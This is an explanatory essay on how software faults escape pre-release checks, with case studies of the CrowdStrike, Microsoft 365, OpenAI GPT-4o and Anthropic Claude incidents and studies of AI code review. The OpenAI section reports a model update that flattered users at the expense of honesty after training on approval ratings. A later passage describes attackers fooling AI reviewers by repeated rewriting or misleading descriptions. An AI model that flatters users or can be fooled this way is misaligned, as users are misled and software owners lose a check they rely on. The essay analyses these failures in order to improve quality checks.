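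Customers' complaints can be an automated signal too. Down Detector, a website that collects reports of failing services, counts the reports in 15-minute intervals and announces a failure when the number rises rapidly above its usual level, according to *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021). This works when many people recognise a problem at the same time, but a few shoppers who were each overcharged by $5 would not produce a visible jump.

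### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Started | What happened | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts | Fix from September 4 |
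| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25–26 | The likeliest next word could drop out of consideration | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12 |

Misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

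An earlier workaround had hidden the fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a similar problem with missing words. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper compiler fault. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A reviewer might have asked whether it was safe to remove the workaround, but the compiler's fault was not in the code under review.

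Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

The earlier calculation suggests why the canary groups didn't help with misrouting. If misrouting raised the rate of bad answers from 5% to 55% on the affected requests (both rates are invented, since Anthropic did not publish any), detecting it with 0.8% of requests misrouted would take about 48,000 graded answers in each group. With 16% misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers would be 13%, and about 200 graded answers in each group would be enough. A modest sample of live traffic could therefore have revealed the problem by the end of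 August. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

User reports led to the investigation, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation, and it began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. The problem was much easier for some users to see than it was in the company's averages. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so one person could get a run of bad answers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

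The reports were less useful for finding the cause. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Reports helped later, when complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the compiler fault and led to the September 12 rollback.

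### Microsoft's outage of November 12, 2026

At Microsoft, there was no signal of a problem for months, until an outage made it obvious. Many customers could not reach their email or other Microsoft 365 services from 16:20 UTC on November 12 until 16:10 the next day, although 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that the severity varied by place and time.

According to the *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final account of November 20, a dormant fault in Windows could make the gateway servers for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, stop responding under heavy load. The fault was triggered because planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have caused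 no disruption without the fault.

Microsoft had shipped the fault in July, in an update that ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to the company's preliminary report, described in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the update passed its load tests because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The fault made parts of a Windows process compete for the same resource, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. A canary comparison during those months could have revealed the fault only if the canary servers had come under an unusually heavy load.

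When servers stopped responding, an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy ones. This normally keeps a service running, but here it spread the failure. Suppose 100 servers share the traffic equally, and the fault freezes any server whose load is 20% above normal. If 14 servers are out of service, the remaining 86 each carry 16% more than usual and keep working. If three more fail for any reason, the other 83 each carry 20.5% more, and all of them freeze. The real fault was less tidy, but within two hours more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. (Constantin gives the lost capacity as nearly 14%, which the preliminary report attributed to an unrelated issue rather than planned maintenance.)

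The usual automatic remedies also failed. When servers restarted, a backlog of traffic overwhelmed them again, and the normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from several months earlier. Engineers wrote a new fix, took groups of servers offline to install it, and gradually returned them to service (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*). Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

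Even a complete repair could not reverse every effect of Microsoft's Outlook outage. Some delayed messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired undelivered, according to a Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). A security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery also ran late. Microsoft sent its first notice to customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began. It plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026.

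### Faults that can wait for a monitor

Monitoring can replace review for faults that are visible, frequent and reversible. Here is how that works out for four possible faults in the online shop:

| Fault | Visible to ordinary monitors? | Frequent? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkout page crashes for one customer in five | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since customers can try again |
| Orders of exactly $50 incur a delivery charge | No | Depends on the shop | Yes, with refunds |
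| Every order copies the customer's address to a public page | No | Yes | No |
| The backup system fails when the main database does | Only when it is needed | No | Perhaps not |

The shop could reasonably rely on a canary release to catch the crash. It could rely on a monitor to catch the delivery charge only if somebody built one that compared charges with the shop's promise. It needs to check for the published addresses and the failed backup before release, because an alarm would come too late.

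Monitoring can also detect a signal that supports the wrong decision. When OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4o on live users, the results favoured the flattering update, so a system that followed users' ratings would have continued the release.

Whether a fault occurs often enough for monitoring to catch it depends on traffic as well as code. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 appears about every 20 days in a shop with 500 orders a day, and many times an hour in one with millions. A large company can therefore leave more to monitoring than a small one, although more customers may encounter the fault before anyone stops it.

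A team has to sort its changes by the worst fault each could plausibly contain, because it cannot sort faults this way before finding them. A new button colour can be released with only a monitor to catch faults, but a change to the code that deletes customers' accounts should not be, however good the monitor is.

The check before release does not have to be a human review. The Microsoft fault depended on the number of processor cores and the load, so a reviewer could easily overlook it in the code. A load test on the newer machines would have been a more direct way to find it.

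## Three faulty releases that passed every check

A fault that reaches users has got past every check, and each check may have missed it for a different reason. Microsoft's load tests, for example, ran on the wrong machines. CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a faulty release in enough detail to trace the fault from one check to the next.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024

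CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on each customer's computer and watches for signs of an attack. Senior vice president Adam Meyers testified to Congress that CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code only occasionally but sends it new detection rules 10 to 12 times a day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

A rule is a list of patterns for the sensor to compare with what is happening on the computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for rules about named pipes, a way for programs to pass data to each other that attackers sometimes abuse. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A rule that needed the 21st value would make the sensor read past the end of those values, into unrelated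 memory. Because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, that mistake could crash the whole computer.

The mismatch got through seven checks:

| Check | When (2024) | Why the fault passed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | By February | No step compared the 21 fields with the 20 values |
| Automated tests | By February | All 12 test cases accepted any value in the 21st field |
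| Microsoft's certification tests | By February | No live rule used the 21st field yet |
| Staged release of the sensor | February | No live rule used the 21st field yet |
| Stress test | March 5 | The test rule accepted any value in every field |
| Four rules on customers' computers | March 5 to April 24 | All four accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Validator for new rules | July 19 | It expected the sensor to supply 21 values |

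The fault survived the automated tests and the four live rules because none of them made the sensor read the 21st value. They all used a wildcard in that field, a pattern that accepts anything, so the sensor could apply it without looking at the value. A single test with a specific word in that field would probably have crashed the test computer.

On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules, one with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator compared that rule with the definitions file, which engineers also used to write rules, so the pattern passed the validator and looked correct to engineers. Only the sensor's code showed that the value was missing, and the validator did not check rules against the code. Meyers testified that the rule "tested as clean or good" and that staff had followed the usual process.

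CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the rules because it trusted the validator, the March stress test and the earlier successful releases. The company had sent out 10 to 12 updates a day for more than a decade, roughly 40,000 in all, and Meyers knew of no earlier failure of this kind. By the rule of three, 40,000 clean updates would limit the risk to about one in 13,000 per update, which at that pace still allows a failure about every three years. But that limit applies only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, and no earlier rule had used the 21st field of this template.

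CrowdStrike sent the rules to all customers at once, at 04:09 UTC, and withdrew them 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. Many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025) cites an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the update hit about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

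In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet-facing systems before, during and after the outage and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they found, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring fetuses. They measured whether systems responded over the internet, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed or whether staff had found a way to keep working.

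Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the faulty file. According to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), automated repairs began on July 22, and about 99% of sensors were back online by July 29.

A staged release would have stopped most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to one computer in 100 and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not do the same for rules because it classed them as configuration, not code. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that the security company Symantec had already begun releasing updates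 gradually after a faulty one crashed Windows computers in 2007.

CrowdStrike has since made changes at almost every layer. The build now checks that the number of values matches the template, the tests try a specific pattern in every field, and the sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also tests each new rule separately, then releases it to gradually larger groups of computers. Customers can delay rules, although Meyers warned that those who wait go without the latest threat information. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to a safe mode.

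### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

CrowdStrike's fault had an obvious symptom, but no test triggered it. The GPT-4o update was already too flattering when OpenAI checked it, but the company had no measurement of flattery to weigh against the good scores.

The problem was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own good. It began in training, where developers use scores called reward signals to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

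Offline evaluations came next. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned that work into release tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back each day. These results were weaker evidence than they seemed that the training had worked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval, and the A/B test it used to judge that training included thumbs-up ratings among its measures.

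Accounts differ on how much the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought the update "felt off", and the reporters describe it as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people had specifically identified the fault before release.

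OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' judgment, which it now calls the wrong decision. It has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this case doesn't show that their judgment should always prevail. If they objected to half of all updates, obeying them every time would block many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the release long enough to write a test for what they were complaining about.

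OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users began complaining immediately. By Sunday the company had decided the update was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test would be a poor way to find such a fault, since it compares a new version with the current one and both may have it.

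OpenAI has promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

### Anthropic's Claude Code change of March 26, 2026

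In the third case, people examined both the code and the product but missed the fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to Claude Code, its programming tool, that was meant to make returning to an old session faster.

As Claude works on a task, its earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every request, Anthropic keeps a processed copy, called a cache, and discards it after a period of inactivity. Someone who returned after more than an hour therefore had to wait while the system reprocessed everything, which also used more of their allowance. The new code was meant to remove old reasoning once, on the first request after such a break, and to keep all reasoning from then on.

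Instead it removed all but the most recent block of reasoning on every request for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. Users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Each removal also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

To expose the fault, a test would have to follow these steps:

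1. Build up some reasoning in a session.
2. Leave the session idle for more than an hour, or simulate the delay.
3. Send a message and confirm that the old reasoning has gone.
4. Send more messages and confirm that the newer reasoning is still there.

A test that stopped at step 3 would pass, because the code worked correctly the first time. Anthropic has not described the individual tests, but it says the change passed unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a customer would) and automated verification.

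The change also passed several human and automated code reviews. The fault involved Claude Code's handling of conversations, the separate interface it uses to send requests to the model, and the model's reasoning feature. A reviewer who read only the changed lines could easily have missed how the three would interact.

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, involved how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the fault even when they tested the version customers had.

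Customers supplied the evidence that staff lacked, and Anthropic credits those who sent specific, reproducible examples. But the complaints were hard to interpret. On March 4 Anthropic had reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, and on April 16 it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which also harmed coding. These two changes and the caching fault affected different people at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline or ordinary variation in feedback. The company had begun investigating in early March, before the caching fault existed, and needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of that fault, which it repaired on April 10.

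InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside analysis of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. Losing its earlier reasoning could explain this change, but so could doing less reasoning by default.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when given access to the other repositories it needed for context, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging for automated review, but it covers only one fault, in code already known to be faulty. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the newer model raised, or whether it would have found the fault without the extra repositories. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, three weeks after the faulty change, so customers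 could not have used it to catch the fault in time.

The company is now giving its review tool access to more repositories and plans to have more staff use exactly the version customers use. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it has promised broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual releases.

### Where human checking would have helped

| | CrowdStrike | OpenAI | Anthropic |
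|---|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A specific pattern in the 21st field | A measurement of sycophancy | Several messages after an hour's break |
| Shared assumption | The sensor supplies every field in the template | Users' approval means the model is better | Claude Code behaves the same for staff and customers |
| Who noticed first | Unclear, but customers' computers were crashing | Expert testers, before release | Users |
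| Would human checking have helped? | Perhaps in February, but probably not in July | Yes, if OpenAI had acted on it | Reviewers and staff missed the fault |

Some of the assumptions and missing tests in the table are inferences from the companies' accounts. In each case, several checks shared a blind spot because they depended on the same assumption, so passing one of them was little evidence that the assumption was true.

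A person who read CrowdStrike's July rule would have seen a reasonable pattern in a field that the template allowed. A reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the fault in February, by comparing the 21 fields in the template with the 20 values in the sensor's code. But software counts more reliably than people do, and the build now makes that comparison every time.

Unlike the automated checks, OpenAI's testers could object to something that nobody had decided to measure. They did so by using the model rather than reading code. Anthropic's staff also used their product, but under conditions that concealed the fault. A company that relies on its staff to notice problems has to make sure they use what its customers use.

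Another human reader might also have missed the Claude Code fault, since more than one person had already approved the change. The later test suggests that access to related code mattered. A human reviewer with the same access might have found the fault too, but Anthropic did not test that.

These three cases can't show how often people or automated checks miss faults. The companies published their accounts after the faults had already affected large numbers of customers. Companies rarely report faults that a reviewer or a test catches before release, and they can't report faults that nobody notices. The cases therefore don't imply that people spot the problem in one faulty release out of three. CrowdStrike's history of about 40,000 updates gives a rough idea of how rare one kind of disaster was, but Meyers did not tell Congress how many faulty rules the validator had blocked in that time.

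## What happened where automated review replaced human review

Public accounts of faulty releases leave out the changes that went well. A fairer test would take every change at a company or project that has moved review from people to software and count the failures that followed. Several studies from 2026 collected such changes, but most did not count the failures.

### One company's shift to automated review

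In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. He and his colleagues analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

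The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers took on much of the extra work:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

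People approved about half of all pull requests without a comment before and after the change. The median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A reviewer can still read the code carefully and approve it without commenting.

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so about nine times as many had no human review. People also commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. Because the company still used human review, its results can't show what would happen if it stopped.

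Careful reviewers did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging, and in 2026 they took about 73. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes to those reviewers and, late in the study, began letting software approve some changes.

He and colleagues could reasonably estimate the effect of AI on output because developers started using it at different times. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so nobody remained under the old system for comparison. They could therefore only describe review before and after the change, during a period when the AI models were also improving.

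### Why reverts and follow-up fixes are weak measures

The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. After opening an AI-written pull request, an author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once He and colleagues adjusted for busy authors opening more pull requests of every kind.

A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Engineers would correct the shop's delivery charge by adding one character rather than reverting the whole update. They also revert harmless changes as a precaution. Suppose 10% of changes contain an escaped fault, and engineers revert one in 20 of those, plus another 1.5% of all changes as a precaution. The revert rate is then 2%. If the share of faulty changes rose by half, to 15%, the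 revert rate would rise only to 2.25%, which a team could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

Follow-up fixes have a different weakness. He and colleagues looked for a bug fix by the same author, in the same repository, within seven or 14 days. They could not tell whether the fix was related to the earlier change, and authors opened a fix within a week of about 45% of pull requests anyway. Their method would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that a customer reported a month later. The study also compared AI-written changes with other changes, not automated review with human review.

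Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold as developers used more AI, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The extra fixes might mean that new code had more faults, or that developers had time to fix old ones. The company's issue tracker could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not have it. They reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and maintainability problems.

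### Faults that automated review would have caught

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it ran its automated reviewer on past code changes. If the reviewer had checked every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website, before they reached users. Anthropic does not say how many incidents it examined or how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

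All of those bugs had already got through the checks Anthropic had at the time, so the result concerns what automated review could add to those checks. It does not show how many of the bugs that people caught would also have been caught by automated review, which a company needs to know before it removes human reviewers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 faults escape a company's existing checks, and an automated reviewer would catch 33 of them. Human reviewers stop another 300 faults that no other existing check would catch. If the company adds the automated reviewer and keeps the human reviewers, 67 faults escape. If it removes the human reviewers, the automated reviewer must also catch 267 of the 300 faults they were stopping, or 89%, to keep the number of escaped faults at 100.

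In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. In half of them, a reviewer had pointed out the bug before the code was merged. In the other half, somebody had reported it later. In its five most prominent comments, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those reported later.

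If people catch a share *h* of a project's known bugs during review, and those two rates hold, the AI reviewer alone would catch

*0.796h + 0.642(1 − h)*

When *h*, the share of bugs that human reviewers catch, is 50%, as in the benchmark, the AI reviewer would catch 71.9%. It would catch more than the human reviewers unless they caught more than about 76%, which is a high rate given how people performed in the older experiments on code reading. But using both would catch 82.1% of the benchmark's bugs, and a company that removed its human reviewers would miss about a fifth of the bugs they now find.

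These figures probably overstate automation's performance in some ways. The AI reviewer did up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases, where finding the bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. But the best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, so current models may do better. The human figure of 50% results from how the researchers assembled the bugs and doesn't measure reviewers' skill.

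People also tended to be better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers tended to be better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An AI reviewer could accept the shop's "more than 50" for the same reason if the programmer had written "free delivery from $50" above it.

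### AI reviewers in public projects

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for AI-written pull requests on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on (127 of 281), compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176). Authors or maintainers closed 34.9% of the first group without merging them, compared with 21.6% of the second.

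The low merge rate doesn't show that automated reviewers let more faults through, because the study did not follow the code after it was merged. It might mean that the reviewers were stopping bad changes. It could also mean that nobody at the project cared enough about the changes to look at them, which would explain both the lack of human comments and the low merge rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame unhelpful comments for pull requests going unmerged. They examined the 98 unmerged pull requests that only automated reviewers had discussed, and in 60% of them fewer than a third of the comments concerned serious matters such as crashes, security or design. But they identified serious comments partly by keywords, and they did not examine merged pull requests in the same way, so the merged ones might have had just as many trivial comments. GitHub's security scanner reviewed more of the 98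 than any other automated reviewer, so the results are not only about language models that read code as a colleague would.

Companies that sell AI reviewers report much better results. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a survey of 609 developers by one of them, Qodo, in which 81% of those who used AI review said that quality had improved. This is the developers' opinion, collected by a company with a product to sell. Qodo also reported that 80% of pull requests received no human comment when AI review was switched on. That could mean either that the code needed no comment or that nobody had read it.

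In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured human review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026, each of which had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. In both periods, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight.

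Human comments fell much further. By June 2026 reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by then (a median increase of 183%), so reviewers may have had less attention to give each line. Some of the extra lines may also have needed less comment.

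Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study, the 2026 figure was about 40%, so part of the decline came from a change in which repositories were included. Bodkin and colleagues did not count faults, so their study doesn't show whether the unreviewed changes caused more problems.

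Other GitHub data suggest the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or an author.

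### StrongDM's ban on human review

People could still review code in all of these projects, but StrongDM forbids it. Newman and colleagues quote the instruction the company gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM relies instead on written specifications and its partly hidden usage scenarios.

The company's account gives no figures for how many faults these checks catch or miss. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule has made StrongDM's software better or worse without a count of incidents, vulnerabilities or customer-reported faults, and a comparison with similar software that people reviewed.

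The argument for replacing human review of AI-written code is that the review is mostly a formality. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people approve this code because it looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too much effort. If so, requiring human approval would delay a company's work without protecting it, and the delay would grow as its agents wrote more code.

The silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues are consistent with part of this argument, but the claim that human review provides "no genuine assurance" goes too far. Yang and colleagues examined 8,639 code review threads and kept 865 in which a reviewer had pointed out a real bug that the author then fixed. Much of that code was older and written by people, so reviewers may catch less today. Even if they caught nothing, which would be a reason to stop paying for their reviews, StrongDM would still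 need evidence that its scenarios were good enough.

Automated reviewers are harder to rely on for security than for catching ordinary mistakes. A reviewer that finds 80% of accidental faults may find a much smaller share of those planted by an attacker, who can keep rewriting a change until a copy of the same model approves it. An attacker could also exploit the weakness in the Selenium example by writing a description that makes a harmful change look safe. Misleading descriptions fool people too, but an attacker can't test them on a particular human reviewer thousands of times. OWASP and Debian require human review partly for security and partly so that a person is responsible for each change.

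The objection about responsibility has become stronger as authors understand less of the code they submit. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors." StrongDM can still hold a named person responsible for a specification and for what the program does. But after an incident, that person may be unable to explain the cause without asking an AI model, perhaps the one that wrote the faulty code.

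Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check for understanding without making people read every change. An independent auditor would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, any release that depended on that work would stop until they could. Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce faults, but they would at least detect a loss of understanding that approval records can hide.

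### What practitioners disagree about

Agarwal and colleagues also studied the wider argument among programmers. They collected 38,709 articles and online discussions, and used AI models to sort and label the claims in a sample of 3,100. Some writers thought human review was delaying delivery and that AI reviewers could take over. Others feared that programmers would stop understanding their own software, or that volunteers would have to deal with large amounts of poor AI-written code.

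From these claims the researchers built a theory with 67 cause-and-effect relationships. Its central idea is that AI's effect on software quality depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. That is plausible, but the theory is a set of hypotheses based on what people wrote online, where enthusiasts and vendors are overrepresented. Even the claims that thousands of programmers repeat still need to be tested.

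Newman and colleagues heard from 2,590 developers at one large company and interviewed 24 others. Of those who could compare their current reviews with earlier ones, 71% said they now focused more on high-level matters such as design and purpose. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools had already dealt with the small problems. Others had too much code to read and no longer had time for the details.

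One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken email viewing in nearly every case. The team noticed only after merging it. Asking whether the change solved the right problem might not have caught the damage.

Of the developers who used AI for review, about 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet those who used it did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. Yang and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment in which expert programmers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The experiment may have used weaker models than the survey's respondents did, but it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of faults caught.

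### Review according to risk at Meta

A company can choose which changes people review, rather than banning human review or requiring it for everything. Yang and colleagues recommend skipping human review only for narrow changes that could do little harm. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study also valued ways to direct reviewers' attention to the most important changes.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a large system of this kind called RADAR, which works roughly as follows:

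1. Fixed rules send some changes to people, such as those to open-source code or code that affects financial reporting.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, a human-written change can continue only if it is among the safest 5%. For AI-written changes the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from a tool with a good record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and it finds no sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security weakness.
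4. Automated tests have to pass before the change enters the shared code.

If a change fails a step, it goes to a person. Mechanical edits, such as renaming something throughout the code, can skip the AI review because engineers have already approved the tool that makes them. A person still reviews some human-written changes after they are merged.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Counting incidents as well as reverts is more useful than counting reverts alone, because it includes failures that affected the live service.

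But Meta gave RADAR the changes it already thought were safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate how well the risk model can sort changes: in their example, the riskiest 10% cause 60% of incidents. The incident rate among the other 90% would then be 13.5 times lower, even if both groups got the same review. Each further rule that removes risky changes would widen the gap. Selection could therefore account for much or even all of the fiftyfold difference.

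The comparison also divides by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. If all the incidents came from the changes it merged, their incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and their revert rate would be about half that of other changes. That would still be a good record. A footnote appears to say that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though it is hard to judge this fairly once the cause is known.

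Meta later relaxed one of the risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and incidents stayed rare. This supports the company's decision to let software approve routine changes, but it doesn't show that RADAR is better than human review, because nobody has compared it with people reviewing equally safe changes.

### A trial that could settle the question

The evidence lacks a comparison of similar changes that differ only in who reviewed them. A company could make this comparison by sorting changes by risk, then randomly assigning the changes at each risk level to review by a person or an AI model. Both groups would go through the same tests, canary releases and monitoring. Engineers would then count incidents, security vulnerabilities and customer-reported faults for at least several months. Whoever traced a failure to a change should not know how that change had been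 reviewed.

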